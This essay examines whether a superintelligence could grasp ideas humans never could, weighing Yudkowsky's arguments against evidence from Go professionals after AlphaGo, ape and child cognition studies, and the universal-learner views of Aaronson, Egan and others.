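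Einstein tested an early version of general relativity against the known irregularity in Mercury's orbit, although Yudkowsky says he used it only at the end, to check his answer. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated a shift of 18 arcseconds a century from that version, but the observed figure is about 43. Einstein later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning it. He needed very little data, but it did help him correct his theory. Yudkowsky himself warns that the people remembered in history are those who reached the truth first on the least evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed.

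### The falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein was nowhere near the limit. He argues for this in *That Alien Message* (2008), the story about a cleverer humanity that receives a message from the stars. The message arrives as a series of pictures, each about four million bits long, ten years apart. By the third picture, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions of space. A superintelligence could do that much thinking in moments, so Yudkowsky concludes that one watching the world through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

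An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits, which is certainly enough. But in a 2023 reply, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argues that almost none of them bear on gravity. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. Newton's theory predicts an attraction between them of a few trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball and enclose it to keep out the wind. Extra frames wouldn't help much, because after the first twenty the viewer already knows how the apple falls.

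titotal also invited readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and then revealed that both were computer-generated. The software that made them included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from those two pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

A mind could have general relativity under consideration before it saw an apple, just by listing every simple set of equations, but this would be of little use. To prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, it would need an observation for which the two make measurably different predictions, and a webcam pointed at an apple can't provide one. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore too strong if it means that pure thought could replace experiments. It is much more plausible that a better reasoner would need fewer of them. titotal agrees that an AI with the information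 humanity had could have found the laws of physics far faster than we did.

### Where Einstein sits on the scale

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky draws a scale of intelligence that extends far beyond Einstein. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, the last two almost touching because, he argues, all human brains have nearly the same design. People tend to picture a much shorter scale, with the least able person at one end and Einstein at the other. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he said it seemed wrong to him and that Einstein should be far to the right.

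In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander compared this scale with the history of computer programs. If the human range is narrow, a steadily improving program should pass through it quickly. But data collected by the researcher Katja Grace showed that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs had also improved gradually before AlphaGo, although their progress seemed sudden at first. In September 2015 no program was known to have beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Alexander also thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

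Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations constantly arise and make some brains work less well than others. Breaking a random part of a machine can easily make it worse, but this tells us little about how hard it would be to improve it. Alexander thought this explanation was incomplete. Perhaps people can use only a small part of their brains for chess, as Yudkowsky had said of Kasparov, and good players can use more than bad ones. But that can't explain driving, because evolution did equip us for the vision and movement it relies on.

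Alexander was left with the possibility that the human range really is enormous. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He knew this was a crude measure. Einstein's brain, at about 1,230 grams, was slightly lighter than the average man's.

Chess programs crossed the human range slowly, which is evidence against a scale that places the least able person just below Einstein, at least for chess. The programs then kept improving, and the best ones now beat every human easily, so the data don't count against the idea that the scale extends far above Einstein.

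### Go professionals before and after AlphaGo

In most fields, nobody can say how good the best humans are in absolute terms. Go is an exception, because records of professional games go back centuries and some programs are strong enough to grade them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other.

After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version 89–11 (Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Beheim gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results,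 and by the usual formula a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) graded 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. The average move reduced the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points compared with the program's choice. The median loss was 1.7 points, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the total loss.

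In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues covered a much longer period. They compared 5,857,513 moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game, with the moves the superhuman program KataGo chose in the same positions, using the estimated chance of winning after each move. The quality of human play was nearly flat for 66 years, although the professionals played full time and studied one another's games. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

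Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in earlier records. Before the programs arrived, these new moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by about 0.6 points and new moves by about 1.1, which almost closed the gap. Players also began to make new moves earlier in the game.

Memorising the programs' moves can't be the whole explanation for the players' improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when the researchers removed these, the rest showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence not found in the records. Players even responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line.

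Go players seem to have improved because they gained access to the programs' reasoning. In the Korean data, Shin and colleagues found that professionals improved little while they could see only AlphaGo's moves. They improved after October 2017, when open-source programs began to show them how likely each side was to win and what would follow from alternative moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. It also reports that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained more.

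Ke Jie's verdict was still too harsh. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes research which found that, over 300 years of games, human moves increasingly matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero. The agreement rose steeply from 2017, but it had been growing since long before then. Beheim studied the choice of opening moves in 118,348 games and found that AI caused only a modest, brief disruption.

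### Low compared with what

The Go results support the low-standards claim in one game. A defender who extends it to science has to account for the fact that scientific achievement is collective. Einstein spent years learning the geometry he needed for general relativity, which Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier. It might therefore be fairer to compare a superior mind with humanity and its libraries than with one person. Beheim suggests thinking of Go, too, as a problem that people have been solving together for almost two thousand years. But the collective human standard in Go was still low enough that AlphaGo Zero, starting with only the rules, overtook the whole tradition within weeks.

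AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of practice. DeepMind reported that the program's strongest version played 29 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. If those games count as evidence, the program used evidence far less efficiently than people do. AlphaGo Zero is a poor example of the frugal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument, even if playing against yourself is closer to thinking than to gathering evidence.

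Calling a standard low also requires something to compare it with. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates those weights with each observation. It would need infinite computing power. He would bet that no mind, not even a superintelligence, will ever come close to using its evidence that well. Every possible mind does badly by this standard, so we can't infer from humans' poor performance how far a real mind could surpass us.

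Nobody knows what perfect play in Go is, so researchers measure players against the best available program. These programs also have weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, using a strategy that another program had found by searching for flaws in KataGo. KataGo is good enough to show that professionals make many mistakes, but they could be further from perfect play than this comparison suggests.

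Even if humans are very bad at discovering things, we might still be able to understand what better minds discover. Mathematicians failed for decades to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but they could quickly check the one an AI model found in 2026. Go professionals had missed good moves for at least 66 years, but within about two years of getting programs that displayed their reasoning, they played noticeably better in positions nobody had shown them.

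Human players didn't catch up with the programs, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue why. It measures how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games this was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, when programs were improving but still weaker than professionals, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Players have learned to accept more complicated positions, but their error rate still climbs as unsettled fights accumulate, while the strongest programs' error rate seems to stay low. This looks more like a shortage of memory and calculation than a missing concept, and a player with unlimited time and a spare board could make up for much of it.

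## The argument from chimpanzees and from differences between people

Professional Go players improved once they could see their programs' reasoning, and students learn quantum mechanics in a few years. Teaching and time can close gaps like these, but Yudkowsky thinks not every gap can be closed this way. In *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that nobody can have certain insights without a brain of sufficient size and design. He adds that humans are not the maximum in this respect, and he doesn't think there should be a maximum.

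Yudkowsky makes the claim in a parenthesis and calls it too deep a topic for the essay, which is about whether people who lived very long lives would run out of interesting things to do. His example is Peer, an immortal character in Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has contributed to group theory, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. Peer is now contentedly carving table legs and has finished 162,329. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, because Peer can learn nothing from carving the next one. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube for the first time learns several new ideas. Yudkowsky would bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve one, let alone to understand those ideas.

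One of these ideas is parity. Suppose someone takes a Cube apart and puts it back together with two pieces swapped. Nobody can then solve it by turning the faces. A quarter turn of one face moves four corner pieces round in a ring and four edge pieces round in another. Moving four pieces round a ring amounts to three swaps, so every quarter turn amounts to six. Any series of turns therefore adds up to an even number of swaps, and repairing this Cube would take an odd number. As a boy, Yudkowsky worked on and off for months on a Cube that someone had reassembled wrongly, until he applied the methods in a library book and discovered that it was unsolvable. A chimpanzee could presumably turn the faces for a thousand years without finding out why the Cube can't be solved.

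### From apes to people and upwards

Since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, our brains have grown to about three times the size of theirs, but still have much the same parts. This modest change opened whole subjects to us, such as algebra and chemistry, that no chimpanzee can begin to study. Another such change might open subjects that no human can begin to study. We can't tell from the analogy what those subjects are, just as no ape could have predicted algebra.

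In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. If he is right, this gap differs in kind from the one between us and Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks the difference lies mostly in the brain's algorithms, not its size. He says that if evolution could have produced humans just by making the *Australopithecus* brain four times larger, we would have evolved much sooner. He informally ranks adding more minds as least helpful, making minds larger or faster as more helpful, and designing them better as most helpful. He admits to "considerable handwaving" in part of this argument.

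Some anatomical evidence supports a difference in design. According to a summary by the University of Texas Medical Branch, researchers compared the connections in human, chimpanzee and macaque brains and found patterns unique to humans in regions of the temporal and parietal lobes linked to language and social understanding.

The analogy doesn't require Yudkowsky's further claim that there is no maximum, because a mind could be far above ours and still have a limit.

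### Would the ceiling be exactly where farming starts?

Bostrom's point about timing left open the possibility that we are barely clever enough to start a civilisation and also close to the limit for any mind. Some people find this too much of a coincidence. On one hypothesis, general intelligence has a single top level, which happens to be the level hominids needed to start farming. On the other, there are many levels, and hominids became cleverer until they reached the one that farming requires. If the ceiling were equally likely to be at any of a hundred levels, the lowest being the one that farming requires, the chance that it was at that lowest level would be 1%.

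The blogger bternarytau (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the speed of brain evolution. The change from the brains of rat-like animals to those of chimpanzees took about 50 million years and major structural changes, but the change from there to human brains took only about 5 million years and minor ones. The blogger thinks such a process was unlikely to end exactly when civilisation began.

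A problem for this version is that human brains stopped growing long before anyone farmed, so civilisation can't have interrupted their growth. The disadvantages of a large brain might have stopped it, but so might a ceiling.

The more general version assumes that the requirements for farming have nothing to do with where the ceiling is. Someone who believes in a threshold can deny this. Perhaps one ability, such as a language in which people can express any idea they can form, is enough both to build a civilisation and to do any possible science. The same step would then take a species to farming and to the ceiling, and there would be no coincidence to explain. Computers are somewhat like this, since a machine with enough memory needs only a few simple operations to be universal. But people who give this answer have to say which ability it is and show that nothing lies beyond it.

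### Tests on apes and small children

How much the analogy supports depends on what separates us from apes. In *New report*, the post that introduced his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky listed the problem of how much of the difference to attribute to humans being individually cleverer than chimpanzees, and how much to a possible one-time gain by our ancestors, such as the ability to build on what earlier generations had learned.

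Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on everything. If human minds are specialised for learning from other people, the children should have been ahead mainly on the social tasks. Each participant worked for three to five hours in all, over several days. Some of the results were:

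| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Fetching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Chimpanzees tied with the children overall on the physical tasks, and orangutans did somewhat worse. On the social tasks, the children were right about twice as often as either ape. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that small children have special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most of an adult's extra abilities come from using those skills. They expected that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

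They also noted that the children did better than the apes on physical tasks that involved judging causes without handling a tool, which doesn't quite fit. So the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, and that would be an improvement in individual reasoning.

The tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 baboons and macaques performed much like apes on the same tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) found that ravens also did about as well as apes on a similar set of tasks. If these tasks can't reliably distinguish a macaque from a chimpanzee, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers may just mean that the tasks don't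 measure the abilities that differ.

Researchers also cannot use toddlers to observe a human mind before culture has affected it. The children had already been talking for about a year. *Some culture is hiding in plain sight in research on child development* (2026) points out that children in industrial societies often copy even the useless parts of a demonstration, while children in subsistence communities with little schooling do so much less. The German children's lead in copying may therefore be partly due to how German parents raise children. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) cites the primatologist Christophe Boesch's objection that scientists apply a double standard, demanding proof that apes learn their customs by imitation or teaching but taking it for granted in people.

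*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people often do well on tests because they already know what kind of problem an experimenter is setting. In the experiment, a paper towel and a reward were dropped into an opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the reward stayed there. Otherwise the reward fell through into a box. Participants had to point to the tube only when the towel had gone in first. For some participants, the experimenter then tipped the reward out of the tube, so the order had an obvious purpose. For the others, the reward came from a separate box, and the order seemed arbitrary.

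Children found the arbitrary version difficult until they were ten or eleven. One chimpanzee, Masindi, learned the version with a purpose after 324 trials, whereas bonobos in an earlier study failed to learn an arbitrary sequence task in 2,400 trials. This is weak evidence about apes, since only Masindi passed and too few chimpanzees reached the final test to compare the two versions. But the children's results show that test-takers can look incapable when they have mostly failed to guess what the experimenter wants.

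### Chimpanzee memory

Some people think chimpanzees are better than us at certain mental tasks. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed a young chimpanzee called Ayumu five numerals on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds, then covered them with white squares. He had to touch the squares in numerical order. Science News' *Chimp Champ* reports that he was right nearly 80% of the time at the briefest exposure, compared with 40% for university students.

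Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions and the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people became as accurate as Ayumu with practice. In another experiment, two trained students did substantially better than he had. Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, quotes a complaint, in a letter to *Science*, that the media kept repeating the original claim. Vinding (2020) still repeats that claim in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay against the ape analogy. Matsuzawa maintains that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, however much they practised.

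Nobody has settled how much chimpanzees can hold in mind either. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) puts it at about two items, whereas the traditional figure for adult humans is seven and stricter estimates are nearer four. The paper likens a chimpanzee's performance to that of a child of four or five. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a test in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.

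If Read and colleagues are right, a small difference in working memory may have produced what looks like a difference in kind between human and chimpanzee minds. A mind that can hold only two things at once can notice that one stick is longer than another, but it will struggle to compare that relation with a second one. Humans get around the limits of their own working memory by writing things down, which gives them unlimited external memory. An animal whose working memory is slightly too small for it to learn to write can't do this.

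Chimpanzees can learn a surprising amount with enough training. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) spent three years and eight months teaching six chimpanzees, who already knew the order of the numerals 1 to 9, to continue to 19. One of them, Pal, trained on 498 days and learned to put two-digit numerals in order with perfect accuracy. Human adults could do the same task with no special training. Pal closed that gap with time, but the experiment tested whether she had learned the order, not whether she understood that 14 is a quantity or why it comes after 13.

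### Better brains or better culture

If better individual brains explain most of the gap between us and apes, the analogy is fairly strong. A further improvement in brains might then give an individual thoughts that nobody else could follow.

If people pulled ahead of chimpanzees mostly through better cultural learning, with each generation keeping what earlier ones had discovered, the analogy is much weaker. A species that did this better than we do would accumulate more discoveries, as Bostrom's MegaEarth would, but we might still be able to understand them in principle.

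Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis that would give the gap between apes and humans a mundane origin. A young chimpanzee can soon explore by itself, but a human baby is curious long before it can move around, so it watches its caregivers. According to the hypothesis, this difference in the first year leaves humans inclined to learn from others throughout their lives, and apes inclined to learn alone. If humans have physics partly because their babies are slow to start moving around, the step from ape to human is weak evidence of what a better brain would do.

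But culture can't be the whole explanation. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* (2025) mentions that chimpanzees raised in human families learn a few hundred words but no grammar, though it allows that other features of their development might account for this. These chimpanzees were surrounded by human culture but could absorb only a little of it. We might be in the same position if we met a culture far richer than our own.

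Evolution may also improve both abilities together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested the two species under similar conditions in zoos and found the Sumatrans better at solving problems. We would expect this if selection for learning from others also makes animals better at learning by themselves.

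The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks people seem further from apes than our biological differences warrant, because language, writing and music developed to suit brains we already had. This favours the cultural reading but doesn't support the view that we can understand everything. If our culture suits our brains, the culture of a species with different brains would presumably suit theirs and might not suit ours.

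### How much can one jump show?

The ape analogy uses a single case. Eyes and echolocation seem to have evolved by small improvements, with no obvious leap, so the sudden growth of human intelligence might be an exception from which we can infer little about what comes next.

Yudkowsky disputes that human intelligence arose in a single jump. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that our ancestors' ability to model one another led to better models of themselves, which supported recursion (putting one thought inside another). He suggests that recursion then made language possible, and that language led to politics, in which anyone who could outwit the others had an advantage. If he is right that there were many steps, another is easier to believe in. But a long series of small steps is also a reason to expect the next to be small, and to doubt that it would put anyone's thoughts entirely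 out of our reach.

Another objection, from Vinding, is that some steps can happen only once. People went from having no symbolic language and no science to having both, and from tools that never improved to technology that each generation builds on. We can now predict the motion of the planets very accurately, and better predictions would not be comparable to going from no physics to physics. He also argues that most of the leap came through culture, between early humans and modern ones, since early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as we do.

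Vinding is right that nobody can acquire language for the first time twice, but it doesn't follow that language was the last step of its kind. The economist Robin Hanson lists animal brains, humans, farming and industry as earlier transitions to faster growth. After any of the first three, an observer could have pointed out that it would never happen again, yet another transition followed. Farming and industry didn't depend on new brains, though, so the list isn't much evidence for cleverer minds. Language also may not have been a single step. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* cites a review that finds some continuity between human language and animal communication, even in syntax. If language developed gradually, there is less reason to think that it took us across a sharp threshold.

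Vinding quotes Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans think abstractly and have sciences of the mind, so we can understand much about minds more capable than ours. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar point about a computer built around an entire star. People can already work out the limits on how much it could compute and how fast it could exchange messages with others like it, and they can use game theory to describe how the programs inside it might compete.

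No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about us, so the analogy exaggerates how ignorant we would be. But knowing what kind of thing a mind is doesn't mean we can follow its thoughts. A doctor can know how much energy a mathematician's brain uses and which parts are active without understanding any of her proof.

Another reply extends the analogy to simpler animals. If a superior mind would be incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs, then dogs should be incomprehensible to some simpler animal. Fish are an obvious candidate, but it seems odd to say that fish find dogs incomprehensible. Perhaps comprehension began with humans, and other animals have none. There would then be only one break, between other animals and us, and one break can't establish a pattern.

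Other animals do seem to understand some things. Reindl and colleagues review evidence that great apes know a solid object will stop at a solid barrier, and that monkeys grasp this less well, so comprehension seems to come in degrees. But animals don't fall into a single ranking with humans at the top. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Similarly, a mind could be far above us in one subject and below us in another.

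### People who never learn algebra

Many people study algebra for years without mastering it. If humans have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can understand anything, their failure needs explaining. Either some people haven't crossed the threshold, or there is no sharp threshold and ability rises by degrees. In the second case, it would be surprising if the possible range of ability ended at the cleverest human who happens to have lived.

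The easiest reply is that failing a course is poor evidence of a limit. A student who needs 400 hours to learn the material will fail a course that lasts 150. Failing algebra also doesn't show that someone can't think abstractly. In an experiment published in 2016, Alexandra Logue and colleagues randomly assigned 907 college students who needed remedial mathematics to a remedial algebra course, the same course with extra workshops, or college-level statistics with workshops. The pass rate in statistics was 16 percentage points higher than in the algebra course without workshops. Statistics is abstract too, so some of the students who would have failed algebra must have lacked something more specific than the ability to think abstractly, or just found algebra pointless.

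This reply doesn't cover everyone, because some people with severe intellectual disabilities never learn to talk or count, whatever their families and teachers do. If there is a threshold, some humans are below it, and the claim has to be that most people, or perhaps only some, can understand anything. A defender can accept this, since a superior mind's ideas would be comprehensible to humans if even one person understood them.

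Time alone may also not close a gap that begins as a difference of degree. Suppose one student learns 20 facts a week and forgets 5% of what he knows each week. He levels off at 400 facts, because by then he is forgetting 20 a week. Another student learns 40 facts a week and forgets 2%, so she levels off at 2,000. She can learn a subject that requires having 1,000 facts in mind, but he can't, however long he studies. Good notes could make up for his forgetting, but only if he can tell which note he needs and what to do with it. If he can, the gap is still not a difference in kind.

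Read and colleagues cite research suggesting that memory is part of the problem. Children with low working memory tend to do badly at arithmetic and word problems, and working memory at age five predicts school performance six years later better than IQ does. Extra paper should help these children more than it would help a child who lacked an essential concept, but they already have paper at school, and many of them still struggle.

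What a person could understand in principle, given unlimited patience, depends on what we count as patience. If a student can't concentrate long enough to learn quantum field theory, some people will say that he could understand it and merely lacks patience, while others will say that concentration is part of intelligence and he has reached his limit. A person with perfect concentration who never got bored would already have a rather different mind from anyone alive. If we allow that much improvement, we need a reason not to allow other improvements to the brain, and with enough of them even a chimpanzee could learn algebra.

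Differences at the other end of the human range suggest that greater intelligence than any person's is possible. A contributor to a discussion at Econlib (2013) points out that many genetic variants affect intelligence and nobody has all the favourable ones. If 1,000 genes mattered equally, and each had a better and a worse version that were equally common, the average person would have 1,000 better copies out of 2,000, because people carry two copies of each gene. The standard deviation would be about 22. Among eight billion people, the person with the most better copies would have about 1,140, a little over six standard deviations above average. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above average. The effects might not keep adding up that far beyond any combination that has ever existed, but it would be strange if they stopped exactly at the level of the cleverest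 person alive.

Such a person would be far better at discovering things, but other people might still understand the discoveries. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, left notebooks containing more than 3,000 results, mostly without proofs. Many of the results baffled his contemporaries. Bruce Berndt, building on the work of earlier mathematicians, went through them one by one in five volumes, the last of which appeared in 1998. Other number theorists can follow the proofs in those volumes, though most people never will.

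## The view that people can understand anything that can be understood

Some people think that humans could eventually understand anything written by any mind, as mathematicians eventually worked through all of Ramanujan's notebooks. Aaronson, Egan and Deutsch have all defended this view. Their arguments are easy to confuse because all three mention universal computers, but Aaronson relies on an analogy with the theory of computation, Egan on what abstract reasoning requires, and Deutsch on what an explanation is. An objection can therefore defeat one argument without defeating the others.

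### Aaronson and extreme slow motion

Aaronson made his argument in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), which replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2045 people would be able to upload their brains to computers. Aaronson expected this to take much longer, but thought it compatible with the laws of physics. He had "real trouble with" the idea that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs.

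Aaronson drew an analogy with computers. Above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. So although Turing machines can do things that no finite automaton can, it doesn't follow that there are machines as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond automata. People who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be impressive, but in Aaronson's view we could still understand the history they made "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

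At that ratio, a person would need about 27 years without sleep to retrace one day of the fast mind's thinking, and the fast mind would have done another 27 years of thinking in the meantime.

The ratio could be far worse than ten thousand. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to simulate every quantum computer, and with the best general methods the time can roughly double with each extra quantum bit. If the superior mind were a large quantum computer, replaying one second of its thinking could take longer than the universe has existed. Aaronson's ceiling concerns only what is possible given unlimited time.

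Aaronson's argument works well against the comparison with dogs. It gives a clear case in which ability has a highest level, so we can't infer from the large gap between dogs and humans that there must be another level above us. It doesn't show that understanding also has a highest level, or that humans have reached it. For that, Aaronson would need to show that a person who replays a thought understands it by doing so, which many people deny.

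He has since changed his mind about other parts of the post. In 2008 he guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in their lifetimes. He now thinks that the Singularity has started, and he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. These concessions are about timing and importance, and a mind that arrives centuries earlier than he guessed could still be one that we could follow in slow motion.

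Aaronson's writing about AI mathematics is consistent with the view in his 2008 post. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day the proof came out, he predicted that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He thought this would probably take years, because they "move only at biological speeds", and wondered how many more such results would appear in the meantime, a backlog he hadn't mentioned in the 2008 post.

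A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), he quotes her first reactions. She called the central construction "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help, but thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". So she didn't take the proof's strangeness as a sign that people could never understand it.

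### Egan's equal footing

Egan gave his version of this view in an interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford, who posted an extract on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Blackford had asked about the ways science has undermined human self-importance since Copernicus. Egan thought this had a limit, because humans have crossed a threshold and now stand "on an equal footing" with any other creature that can reason abstractly.

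Egan compared two of his own computers. If he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he could program his Amiga 500, from 1988, to do anything his 2008 iMac could do except respond to outside events in real time. The cheapest iMac of that year had a gigabyte of memory, which would fill about 1,200 of the Amiga's disks. Egan suspected that the same is broadly true of minds. Aliens with a billion years of history would know much that we don't, but with enough patience "and a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us.

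This is a claim about understanding, whereas Aaronson's ceiling is about computation. Egan thinks every abstract reasoner uses the same basic set of general-purpose tools. He doesn't list them, but a result in logic gives his view some support. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that a handful of simple rules are enough to derive everything that follows from any set of axioms in standard (first-order) logic. If the aliens gave us their axioms, those rules could derive every theorem that follows from them, and no other valid rule of inference would yield more. However, Gödel's result doesn't guarantee that we could grasp the concepts in the axioms or see why anyone would choose them.

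One of Blackford's readers connected Egan's view with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we could make no sense of a language we couldn't translate at all. If we couldn't interpret any of the noises aliens made, we would have no grounds for calling them a language. This is a reason to expect some common ground with any being we recognise as a thinker. But we might be able to translate everything the aliens said about food and weather and still not understand their physics.

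Another reader thought Egan had put too much weight on hardware. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same computers, yet Rybka is about 400 Elo points stronger, so Chessmaster should score about one point in every eleven games against it. Egan could answer that a computer running Chessmaster can run Rybka instead, just as his Amiga could run the iMac's programs. But nobody can load a new program into a human brain. People have to learn, so the Amiga is a good model for us only if we can learn anything that another mind knows, which is what Egan set out to show.

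### Ants with universal hardware

A third reader objected that earthworms have neurons and sensors too, so by Egan's argument they should be able to understand us. People who describe humans as universal learners face the same objection, usually with ants as the example.

According to the universal-learner view, a motivated human with enough time can learn anything that any mind can learn, using paper or a laptop for whatever doesn't fit in working memory. On this view, evolution passed the last important threshold in intelligence somewhere between honeybees and people, so a superintelligence would be something like an immensely clever person with a huge memory.

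But a universal computer can be very simple. In 1962 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with only seven internal states and four symbols, whose complete instructions fit in a table with 28 entries. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons, more than enough to carry out those instructions if evolution had wired them for it, and it could use marks on the ground as its tape. If being a universal computer were enough to understand anything that can be understood, an ant wired this way should be able to learn quantum mechanics.

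Defenders of the view reply that you can't teach an ant to use its hardware in this way. You can teach a person to follow Minsky's table, and a person invented it. So the ant may have universal hardware, but only humans have software that can learn anything.

This answers the objection about ants, but it weakens the argument. If hardware isn't enough, the theory of universal machines no longer shows that we can understand everything. The view now depends on how much we can learn, and nobody has proved that there are no minds between those that can learn only a narrow range of things and those that can learn everything. Chimpanzees can learn to order numerals up to 19, but as far as anyone knows they can't learn algebra. Similarly, we can learn algebra but might be unable to learn something that a superior mind could. The fact that we have never come across an idea that humans can't grasp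 isn't evidence that there are none, because no one can describe a concept that no one can form.

More careful defenders try to say what the special software does. They think a universal learner must be able to describe any situation, however new, and use that description to make plans straight away. Most animals seem to learn what a thing is and what to do with it at the same time, by trying it, as a monkey does when it tastes an unfamiliar fruit. But a person who has never heard of noughts and crosses can listen to the rules, think for an hour without playing, and then beat an opponent who moves at random. She will probably work out that the centre square is valuable. If a mind can describe anything and plan with any description, it is hard to see what further improvement in kind there could be.

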